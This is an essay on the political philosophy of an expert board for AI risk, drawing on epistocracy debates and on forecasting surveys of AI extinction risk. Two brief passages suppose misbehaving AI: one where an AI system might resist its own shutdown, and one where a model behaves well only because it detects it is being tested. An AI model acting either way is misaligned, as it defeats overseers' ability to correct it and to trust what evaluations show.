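There is good evidence that politics is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Enforcement of those rules began only in August 2026. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls for national institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly. Ord points out that preventing extinction benefits the whole world while each country bears its own costs, so governments tend to do too little. Companies that signed the White House accord also have some influence over their own oversight, because they choose their auditors.

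Delegating decisions to an expert board could save time even if a political system that is slow to regulate AI is also slow to create the board, because governments need to create it only once, while AI may require new decisions every month. The influence of AI companies is harder to avoid, because many of the people who best understand the most capable systems work for those companies or used to, and a board would have to recruit from the same small group.

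### Urgency, stakes and competence

Urgency is a good reason to grant temporary powers but a weak reason to grant permanent ones. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, by custom for no more than six months, and its constitution broke down after Sulla and then Caesar held the office without that limit. If a dangerous model might appear next spring, somebody may have to act before there is time for a long public debate. But a settlement meant to last thirty years leaves plenty of time for debate after the first few years, so urgency becomes a weaker reason to exclude slower institutions the longer the danger lasts.

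Defenders of a lasting settlement can reply that a time limit is also dangerous. Computing power will probably get cheaper, so the risk may grow, and a laboratory that knows when a ban expires can prepare to race on that day. These are serious reasons for lasting rules, but they do not show that the same body should interpret those rules without renewed approval. Governments could keep a cap in force indefinitely and still require the board to seek a new mandate every few years.

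High stakes also favor expert rule only if the experts are more reliable than the government. Suppose a bad decision would cause a loss L, and a government would make it with probability p and an expert board with probability q. Handing the decision to the board reduces the expected loss by (p − q) × L. If the board is less reliable, the handover increases the expected loss, and higher stakes make the increase larger. The size of L is not evidence of which is more reliable.

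A better argument from high stakes favours a single decision-maker, whether or not that decision-maker is an expert. Suppose that five governments each decide whether to allow a system that would be disastrous, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly allowing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single board that is no wiser. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If the system is instead safe and valuable, and each decision-maker has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it, the single board would refuse it one time in ten, while all five governments would refuse it only one time in 100,000. Real governments copy one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but centralising the decision would still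 make disaster less likely and needless prohibition more likely.

The competence principle fits AI well in one respect. Brennan bases it partly on the claim that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk, and executives who decide to train a dangerous model expose people to a risk they never agreed to. The principle therefore casts doubt on the companies as well as on voters. However, it can only disqualify people from deciding, and Brennan says explicitly that it leaves open whether anyone should be boss. If MIRI is right that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, then nobody, including experts, is competent to approve one. That supports a ban more directly than it supports a board that can grant exceptions. Even a ban imposes a momentous decision by force, so whoever enacts it would have to meet the same standard.

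Brennan's recommendations also differ greatly from a worldwide board. In the Los Angeles Times, he writes that an epistocracy should keep judicial review and a bill of rights, and should spread power widely because concentrating it among a few people invites abuse. It would also be impossible to test a worldwide settlement the way he would test a voting exam. The EU's AI Office can show how well officials judge models in one market, but a training cap in only one region would mostly show where developers move to avoid it.

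### What AI safety advocates ask for

Few people who warn of catastrophe from AI defend expert rule as such, and many ask for public support. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban and urge ordinary readers to press their elected representatives for it. The campaign group PauseAI wants to halt the most powerful systems until developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Ord warns people who worry about existential risk against taking drastic action on their own. These are arguments for persuading the public, but some of the bodies that advocates propose would give experts a great deal of power once governments created them.

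The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign. Under those terms, scientists could keep the ban in place by withholding their agreement but could not end it without public support. The signatories did not specify who would judge when either condition had been met.

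## Does knowing more about AI give anyone the right to command?

Suppose the treaty's technical board would decide better than governments or companies. Its members would still be like Brennan's dietitian sister-in-law, who knows what he should eat but has no right to make him eat it. A defender of the board has to argue from its better judgment to a right to decide, and philosophers disagree about whether any such argument can succeed.

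### From truth to authority

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, divides the case for epistocracy into three tenets. The truth tenet holds that there are correct standards for judging political decisions, whatever procedure produced the decisions. The knowledge tenet holds that relatively few people know those standards better than everyone else. The authority tenet holds that their superior knowledge justifies their having political authority over others. Many democrats attack one of the first two tenets, but Estlund thinks both are hard to deny and rejects only the third.

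He means truth in a minimal sense: if discrimination is unjust, then it is true that discrimination is unjust. People who deny even this have trouble explaining politics, because campaigners for civil rights laws think those laws are better than the alternatives. Fairness alone doesn't explain the value of elections. Tossing a coin is perfectly fair, since nobody has influence over the result, and it is much cheaper than a vote. People presumably want a vote because they expect voters to judge at least a little better than a coin.

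The usual objections to the knowledge tenet also fail. It requires only that some people know more than others, not that they be infallible. People would disagree fiercely about who knows more, but somebody can know more without anyone else recognising it. People can also deserve equal respect while differing in political judgement, which depends partly on upbringing and education.

Both tenets seem plausible for AI, where some questions have correct answers and specialists know more of those answers than most voters do. But Estlund's knowledge tenet is about standards for judging decisions, so knowing how models behave would satisfy only part of it.

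The authority tenet commits the expert/boss fallacy by inferring a right to rule from expertise. In a 2006 exchange with Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund considered a premise that might justify this inference, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. Under that premise, people would only need to determine whether Catholicism was correct to know whether Catholics had a right to rule, and Catholics with enough power could settle the question themselves. Estlund thought the argument was no better for economists, and it is no better for AI safety researchers.

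### Mistaken objections and disqualified ones

Estlund explains why the inference fails by appealing to his general acceptability requirement, under which power over other people needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. He never fully defines "qualified", but one of his examples of a disqualified view is the belief that one's own race has a right to rule other races. The objections of someone who holds that view carry no weight, because otherwise Nazis could block the justification of any decent law.

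Many false views are still qualified. Estlund argues that even if the Pope knows God's will directly, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be mistaken, but their objection would still count.

Under Estlund's test, the objection of an arms dealer who opposes the technical board because he wants to sell dangerous models to terrorists doesn't count. Yann LeCun dismisses the fear that advanced AI will kill everyone, but he knows the field, and even if he is wrong, his doubts are neither crazy nor vicious, so his objection would count. If the only justification for giving power to MIRI's researchers were that they understand the danger better than he does, that justification would fail the test even if it were true.

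This can look like indifference to the truth, since it lets an error defeat a correct argument. Estlund replies with the example of an argument for compulsory Bible study, which assumes that Christianity is a supremely important truth and that the state should force schools to teach such truths. Somebody could accept that Christianity is true and still deny that the state may enforce it. Whether the state may do so is a question with a true answer, but we can't find that answer just by caring about truth. Estlund admits that this reply only defends his requirement against an objection and does not prove it.

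The requirement that a rule be acceptable to all qualified people also applies to itself, which is a problem for anyone who defines "qualified" to suit themselves. Estlund imagines that the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, all agree that only their own objections matter. That rule would be acceptable to everyone it counts. Safety researchers could likewise count only people who are alarmed about AI, and enthusiasts could count only people who are not. Estlund concludes that agreement within a group is not enough, and that an account of who is qualified must also be true. A board therefore cannot make itself legitimate by defining its critics as unreasonable, though the requirement is still only as clear as the account of who is qualified.

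AI raises a difficulty that Estlund's examples do not. When a justification for power fails, his default is that nobody has that power. In a domestic election, this leaves citizens with equal votes, but in AI it could leave companies free to train whatever they like. A company that trains a dangerous model gives nobody orders, so the requirement does not apply to it, even though it may put far more people at risk than the board does. Defenders of the board can fairly complain that this makes it harder to stop dangerous training than to do it.

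Estlund's account could still allow for a settlement led by safety concerns. He holds that a law can be legitimate even if qualified people object to its content, as long as they could all accept a justification for the procedure that produced it. A treaty might meet this standard even if a claim to superior knowledge would not. Its defenders would then have to show that the way governments adopted it was acceptable, including to people whose governments do not represent them.

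### Disqualifying the incompetent

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan accepts the truth and knowledge tenets but replaces the authority tenet with an anti-authority tenet: if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies not giving them authority over others. His competence principle, which he uses to condemn the verdicts of bad juries, is a version of this tenet. Under the principle, voters who fail an exam lose power because they are incompetent, so Brennan doesn't have to claim that those who pass have earned a right to rule.

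He gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient's bronchitis by consulting a witchdoctor. The witchdoctor burns some animal fat, throws in alphabet soup and reads the name of a drug in the letters. The doctor wrongs the patient by prescribing it, even if it happens to be the right drug. The patient can object without claiming that some better doctor is entitled to treat him.

Brennan applies this to voting because every vote is a small share of power over other people. In an electorate of 100 million, each voter has one hundred-millionth of that power. If 40 million fail the exam, each of the others has one sixty-millionth. The increase is tiny, but 40 million people now live under rules they have no vote on.

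Brennan accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement and concedes that epistocracy seems to violate it, because reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line. He imagines Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever, reasonable sister supports one of them. Following her sister might make Sally a competent voter, yet she would fail the exam. Brennan therefore concludes that universal and restricted suffrage are both unjust, but that restricted suffrage is less so. The paper *Against Democracy Epistocracy* objects that he has not shown current voters to be incompetent in the relevant way, and that his remedy would have the same injustices he finds in democracy.

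Even if Brennan is right about elections, his argument does not by itself justify giving power to a board of AI experts. Removing incompetent voters leaves a smaller electorate whose members already had the vote. Removing everyone who is incompetent to judge AI might leave a few hundred researchers or tens of thousands, depending on the standard. The anti-authority tenet gives no reason to choose fifteen particular people from that group and give them power they did not have before.

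Defenders could fill the gap with a lottery, an election or appointment by governments. The board's right to decide would then come from that procedure, and its members' knowledge would explain why they were a good choice. Defenders could also follow Brennan's comparative method and argue that an unjust board would be less unjust than leaving the decisions to companies. This argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the board would perform better, not just that the companies perform badly.

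### Lippert-Rasmussen's critique

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, objects that Estlund makes epistocracy look like rule by a tiny, despotic elite, when there are many milder versions. Extra votes could vary by subject, so that teachers' votes counted for more in a referendum on schools and judges' votes counted for more in one on criminal justice. Nearly everybody already accepts one mild form of epistocracy, that adults should have authority over children.

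A board with power only over AI training would be epistocratic about one subject. It would be less threatening than Plato's rulers because its members would have to obey other people's rules on everything else. But Lippert-Rasmussen's scheme is attractive partly because everyone might belong to the favoured group on some subject. For example, teachers who defer to judges on crime get extra weight on schools. An AI treaty would favour only AI experts, and its single subject could grow to include much of the economy.

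Estlund thinks a reasonable person could reject extra votes for the educated because educated people might have unnoticed biases. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the same suspicion applies to the whole electorate. He argues that an objection is disqualified if it applies equally to every possible arrangement and the objector has to accept one of them. Someone who opposes the AI board because its members might have hidden biases would therefore have to explain why the same isn't true of ministers and executives. Evidence of a particular bias among the members would be a better objection.

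His most awkward case for Estlund is a country in which almost everyone is a Nazi. Since Estlund disqualifies Nazi objections, his requirement cannot prevent the few citizens who are not Nazis from ruling. Estlund might accept this, but then he would have to explain why a person with no information on a subject still counts as qualified. An AI safety advocate could reasonably ask why people who have never looked at the evidence count as qualified. Answering that would not remove the main opposition, because many people who dispute the danger have worked on AI for decades.

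Lippert-Rasmussen offers another reason why knowledge need not bring authority, even if everyone agrees who the experts are. The available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose a board of experts caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, which would be the safest rule if everyone followed it, but several governments that had no part in the decision ignore it and train in secret. If all the governments had negotiated together, they might have agreed on 10²⁵ and kept to it. The experts consider that cap too lax, but it would have made the world safer than the one that was ignored. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people may be unable to summon the same effort for a decision they took no part in, even if they accept that the experts know best.

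He claims only that this can happen. If governments trusted a scientific board more than they trusted one another, the same reasoning would favour the board. On this reasoning, the case for expert authority depends on how people respond to experts as well as on what the experts know.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how expertise could create authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons he already has by following her directives than by trying to work out what to do himself. In a 2006 essay he added that acting correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself, which may not be so when choosing whom to marry. When both conditions hold, a directive replaces the person's own assessment, because someone who obeys only when he agrees gets no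 benefit from the other's better judgement.

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) illustrates a version of the idea with a heart attack on a plane. A doctor cannot perform the resuscitation himself, but he can direct another passenger. She already has a duty to save the patient's life if she can do so with little sacrifice. Following the doctor's directions is the best way to fulfil that duty, so she ought to do what he says because he says it.

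Suppose the technical board orders an engineer to pause a training run because her model has become good at breaking into computer systems. Even before the order, she had a reason not to expose strangers to serious harm. She would probably act on that reason better by obeying than by relying on her own judgment, because the board has seen confidential results from a dozen companies, including one where the same skill led to an accident, whereas she has seen only her own model and will lose a bonus if she stops. Getting the answer right also matters more than her freedom to decide, because other people would suffer the harm. On Raz's account, she has a duty to pause even if she privately thinks the board is too cautious.

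The board would have authority over her only on matters where its judgment is better than hers. If it told her how to fix a fault in her own software and she understood the fault better, she would have no duty to obey. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, the board could have authority over a junior engineer on a question where it had none over a leading researcher. Raz's account therefore doesn't support a board's claim to the same authority over everyone.

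A citizen who only wants to use a system is in a different position. Suppose the board closes a biology model to the public because it could help somebody make a deadly virus, and a man with a rare disease wants to use it to look for treatments. He also has a reason not to endanger others, but he doesn't intend to make a virus, and he knows this better than the board does. The board is a better judge of whether the model would help a murderer, but its rule doesn't correct any mistake he would make about his own conduct.

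The rule covers him because the company cannot distinguish him from the few people who would misuse the model. If he has a duty to comply, it is probably a duty to do his part in a scheme that protects everyone only if it includes nearly everyone. That duty comes from the need for a common rule, so a board with no special knowledge could have authority for the same reason. The board would also have to judge whether the lives the ban might save outweigh the treatments it might delay, which knowing biology does not settle. He might also reasonably think that decisions about his own health are partly his to make.

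### Knowing whom to obey

Viehoff thinks that Raz's approach supports much less expert rule than it seems to. Expert authority makes up for the unreliability of the person who obeys, so it does not help someone who would find it just as hard to work out whom to obey as to answer the original question.

Suppose a woman judges correctly whether AI systems are safe 70 per cent of the time, while a real expert is right 90 per cent of the time and a false expert 30 per cent. If she picks the real expert with probability r and defers to whomever she picks, she will be right with probability 0.9r + 0.3(1 − r), which is more than 0.7 only when r is above two thirds. Viehoff sets a stricter condition: she must be better at recognising who has authority than at judging the question itself, and usually much better. That would be correct if false experts were always wrong, because she would then have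 to pick the real one more than 78 per cent of the time. The threshold is lower when false experts are sometimes right by luck.

People can benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that she is one. Children, for example, do better by obeying their parents simply because they are their parents. Viehoff calls this kind of policy opaque. Under a transparent policy, people obey someone because they recognise her expertise. He thinks that neither can justify expert rule over a whole society with diverse moral views.

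Political rulers, unlike the doctor on the plane, claim to settle what people should do all things considered, so they would need moral expertise. They also claim authority over almost everyone, so most people would have to recognise the same expert. A customer who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, but he can judge somebody's record on moral questions only against his own considered moral views. If people follow transparent policies, those with different views will therefore choose different experts. Traits that are easier to check, such as impartiality, are too common to single out one person.

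Under an opaque policy, the public would obey anyone with a certain title without knowing why the title had been a good guide. This might get everyone to obey the same person, but it could easily go wrong. People who wanted power would seek the title without acquiring the knowledge, and the public could not tell when to stop relying on the title. An AI company would have a strong motive to get its own people appointed to a board that the public obeyed in this way.

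Viehoff's argument has less force against a board with a narrow technical task. He accepts that a government's chief scientist might have authority over citizens who already have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease. By the same reasoning, a board could have authority over engineers if governments had already decided to stop any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and the board only determined which models give that help. It would still matter whether engineers could recognise a competent board. A board that also decided how much risk to accept for a new medicine would need the kind of moral expertise that Viehoff thinks people cannot agree on.

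He also distinguishes a duty to obey people because they are experts from a reason to appoint experts to offices whose authority has another source. If people already have reason to obey the holder of an office, perhaps because somebody has to coordinate them, they are better off when a competent person holds it. They benefit even if they cannot recognise her competence, as long as whoever appoints her can. This is a more promising defence of the technical board, whose authority could come from the treaty while its members' knowledge improved its decisions.

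Even so, Viehoff denies that experts have a right to office, since they could be honoured in other ways, such as with a Nobel Prize. He also advises caution about fixing qualifications in rules meant to last decades or centuries, because the abilities an office needs may change. A lasting AI treaty that reserved seats for specialists in today's training methods might exclude the people it needed twenty years later.

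### Believing, obeying and being forced

Someone who says that governments should listen to AI safety experts may mean that people should believe the experts, that people should obey them, or that the experts may use force, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

If specialists who tested a model agree that it can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, a person without training should usually believe them. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* argues that something is wrong with the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking and with treating every rational person's judgement as relevant. The case for believing specialists is weaker where they disagree, as they do about whether advanced AI would kill everyone. Believing them also does not by itself oblige anyone to obey them, since a patient can believe everything her doctor tells her and still refuse the operation.

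A duty to obey has to come from the directive itself. Viehoff points out that people would have a duty not to murder even if no law forbade it, so that duty does not show that the law has authority. Similarly, if a training run would obviously kill thousands of people, the engineer must stop it whether or not a board exists. The board's authority matters when the danger is uncertain or the limit is partly arbitrary, as when the cap is 10²⁴ operations rather than twice that.

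Permission to use force can exist without a duty to obey, as in the earlier case of inspectors who seal a data centre. Conversely, if you promise a friend that she can choose the route on a walk, you have a duty to follow her choice, but she may not force you to. A record of accurate predictions about AI might therefore be a good reason to believe the board without giving it permission to use force or creating a duty to obey it.

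### Stopping a dangerous run

Any passer-by may restrain the would-be arsonist in the earlier example, even if she has no office and no expertise in fire, because she is protecting the people in the house. If a company were about to start a training run that would kill many people, and nothing gentler would stop it, others could presumably use force for the same reason. Developers already have a duty not to start such runs, and a treaty against them would enforce that duty, so they could not object merely that nobody had put the inspectors in charge of them.

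This argument avoids much of the dispute about expert authority, but knowledge still matters as evidence of the danger. Nobody reasonable doubts that a lit match can burn down a house, whereas many informed people doubt that a large training run will cause a catastrophe. Philosophers also disagree about whether defensive force is permissible when strong evidence points to a threat that doesn't exist. Under the stricter view, inspectors who sealed a harmless data centre would wrong its owners even if they had good reason to think it dangerous.

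Governments often use force against conduct that only risks harm. Police stop drunk drivers, although most would get home without hurting anyone. But the need to protect others cannot by itself explain why the legal alcohol limit is one exact number. A driver slightly over it may be safer than an exhausted driver under it. The law needs a clear limit that police can check, and somebody must have the authority to choose it.

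Scher and colleagues set MIRI's proposed cap low as a precaution, so it would probably stop many harmless training runs. An engineer on one of those runs threatens nobody, so using force against her would need a justification other than stopping a threat, such as the need for one limit that every country can verify.

Defence of others also cannot justify the board's power to grant exceptions, because it justifies stopping a dangerous training run, not allowing one. If the board lets a drug company train a larger model, it exposes everyone to a risk for the sake of a new medicine, and it needs some other reason why it should be the one to make that choice.

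If protecting others were enough to justify command, any government or private group that thought a training run dangerous could claim the right to stop it. John Locke thought that people without a government may punish wrongdoers themselves, but that they judge their own cases badly and need a common judge. That is a strong argument for an international body on AI. Expertise would matter in choosing the body's members, but its authority would come from the need for a single judge whose rulings everyone accepts.

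Governments that sign a treaty can agree to accept such a judge, including its mistakes and partly arbitrary limits. Other governments have not agreed to this, so the signatories would have to defend acting against them mainly by pointing to the danger. That might justify stopping a training run that strong evidence shows would be catastrophic, but not bombing a data centre merely because its engineers had exceeded 10²⁴ operations.

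## Can outsiders tell who the real experts on AI risk are?

Even if a technical board gets its authority from a treaty, it is useful only if governments appoint people who understand the danger. Most ministers and most of the voters who elect them are novices about AI. If they cannot tell who the real experts are, the case for an expert board fails in practice, even though the experts exist. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

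Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinion of his own on the subject or doesn't trust the one he has. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert offers, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified third parties think of them, their interests and biases, and their past records. He concluded that the choice is often daunting but not always hopeless.

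Alvin Goldman defined an expert, in the strong sense, as someone who holds many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, experts are people who know the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if they are wrong about the main questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun both know the arguments about superintelligence but disagree about whether it would kill everyone, so at most one of them can be an expert on that question in the strong sense. It is therefore much easier to choose people who know the literature than people who are right.

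### Following the arguments

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice can't check it. A minister can check whether a company released a model in March, but not an alignment researcher's claim that the model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Most of the premises that matter are esoteric, so novices can seldom judge a technical argument directly.

Outsiders may still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every point and her opponent repeatedly cannot, Goldman thinks a novice has some reason to believe that the first expert knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies can also come from good coaching, which both AI companies and their critics can afford.

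The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that brought together 169 forecasters from June to October 2022. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead them to converge on good predictions.

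The AI experts and superforecasters did not converge. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Twenty-nine AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered that question, which counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent for the experts and 2.13 per cent for the superforecasters.

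The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. The worried side replied that an AI system might try to prevent its own shutdown, might invent weapons nobody had foreseen, and would need to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

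Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive accounted for only a minor part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The median superforecaster then put extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 6 per cent. Without that assumption, the superforecasters who took the survey had given 0.225 per cent and the experts 2 per cent. The experts' estimate fell only from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

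Most superforecasters were novices about AI, but they were unusually careful and had months to hear the experts' case. If they could not tell from the arguments that the experts were right, a busy minister is unlikely to do better. The superforecasters may still have been wrong. Karger and Rosenberg's team suspects that people on both sides sought evidence for their own views, since nobody could be proved wrong for decades. The format may also have limited persuasion. Some participants complained of slow exchanges in comment threads with anonymous teammates, and one commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

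### Counting the experts

A novice who can't follow the arguments might ask what most experts believe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority who gave much higher answers pulled the mean up.

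The result depends on who is asked. Researchers put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about the danger. Individual specialists disagree as widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

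Researchers seem to agree more about when powerful AI will arrive, but their forecasts depend heavily on how it is defined. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not give the same odds that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that researchers optimistic about their field will be more likely to respond.

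The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The Institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such a system would exist before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

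Those dates are less certain than they look. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 and the same chance that it would take until after 2065. The Institute also asked whether most panel members would agree that such a system existed, so the experts were partly predicting one another's opinions. This is a sensible way to settle a vague question, but it means the panel judges its own forecasts.

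Agreement also counts for less when experts copy one another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a hundred followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He shows why with probability theory. Let *H* be the claim that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and suppose that two researchers, X and Y, both believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is

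If two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H about AI risk, the strength of the evidence their agreement gives an outsider for H is the likelihood ratio [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]. The second factor measures how much Y's belief adds to X's. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, that factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

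If expert Y is just as likely to follow expert X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a novice initially gives a hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true, and X is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes it should raise the novice's estimate to 25 per cent. Learning that Y believes it too should raise the estimate to 50 per cent if Y is equally reliable and reached his view independently, but should leave it at 25 per cent if Y simply trusts X.

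Goldman thinks a second expert's agreement can add evidence even if he didn't work in isolation from the first, as long as he has answered objections that the first never thought of. Outsiders rarely know who has done this. Researchers who fear AI have often read the same few books and talked to the same people, and researchers who dismiss the fear may have picked up their view from one another. A survey with 1,321 answers can't show how many of them are independent.

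### Who certifies the experts?

Patients usually trust a doctor because a medical school and a licensing board have certified her. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since certifiers pass people who have mastered what the certifiers believe. Credentials work in medicine because outsiders can see whether the patients of trained doctors tend to recover, which gives them some reason to trust the certifiers.

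AI safety has no licensing board, and outsiders can't judge its experts by their results as they might judge a doctor by whether patients recover. A government looking for experts on AI catastrophe might reasonably turn to the people who work on preventing it, but this selects people partly for believing that the danger is real. If a thousand equally competent people studied the question and only the fifty who became alarmed made it their career, anyone who consulted only the resulting field would find all fifty agreeing that the danger is real. The other 950 would have gone back to their previous work, and nobody would think of them as experts on AI catastrophe.

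It is therefore circular to treat membership of the field as evidence that the field is right. Volcanologists all believe in volcanoes, but outsiders can check that belief by watching an eruption. The worry applies to real samples. In the Institute's tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters said that they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

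Consulting everyone who builds AI would not solve the problem, because people who think a technology is likely to be disastrous may be less inclined to spend their careers building it. Knowing how to build a model is also different from knowing what thousands of its successors would do to a society. Safety researchers could still be right, since somebody who examined good evidence of danger would probably join them. But an outsider who has already weighed their evidence shouldn't count their job titles as more evidence.

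### What each side has to gain

Goldman thinks experts' interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A reader who doesn't understand oncology can still treat the company studies with more caution.

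For AI, the interests are harder to judge. AI companies have an obvious reason to play down the danger, but some people suspect they exaggerate it to make their products sound powerful. Safety nonprofits depend on donors who share their fears. Hubinger's estimate could be an honest warning from someone with a financial reason to keep quiet, or it could suit a company that presents itself as the careful one. His warnings would be more credible if they cost him money, but an outsider would have to know a good deal about his finances and his employer's strategy to be sure.

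Bias is worse when a whole field shares it. Goldman points out that a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. A novice who asks another member for a second opinion will then hear the same exaggeration. Asking critics outside the field helps, but they may be competing for the same grants.

### Keeping score

Goldman suggests that a novice's best evidence of expertise may be past success. A novice in 2000 could only have guessed whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If the same person repeatedly gets such predictions right, novices can infer, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something they don't.

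The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this for AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 concerned the abilities of AI systems. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
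| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On average, they gave the actual results a probability of 9.7 per cent, while the AI experts gave them 24.6 per cent. This is some evidence that the specialists better understood how fast AI was progressing.

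The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or even one that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur.

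Participants' near-term accuracy did not predict their views on long-run risk. The Institute compared their scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A novice who trusted the most accurate forecasters would have learned nothing about whether to be more or less afraid of AI. Thirty-eight questions are a small sample, and more tournament questions will have answers in 2030, so a relationship may still appear.

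More recent forecasts have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 that asked how well AI would do on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

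That conclusion may be too strong. According to a comment on the Institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the number that some AI system could solve. Somebody who saw only the percentages would think that the experts had been wildly wrong, which shows how hard it is for a novice to read a track record. Some philosophers object to Goldman more generally that it takes expertise to use his evidence well.

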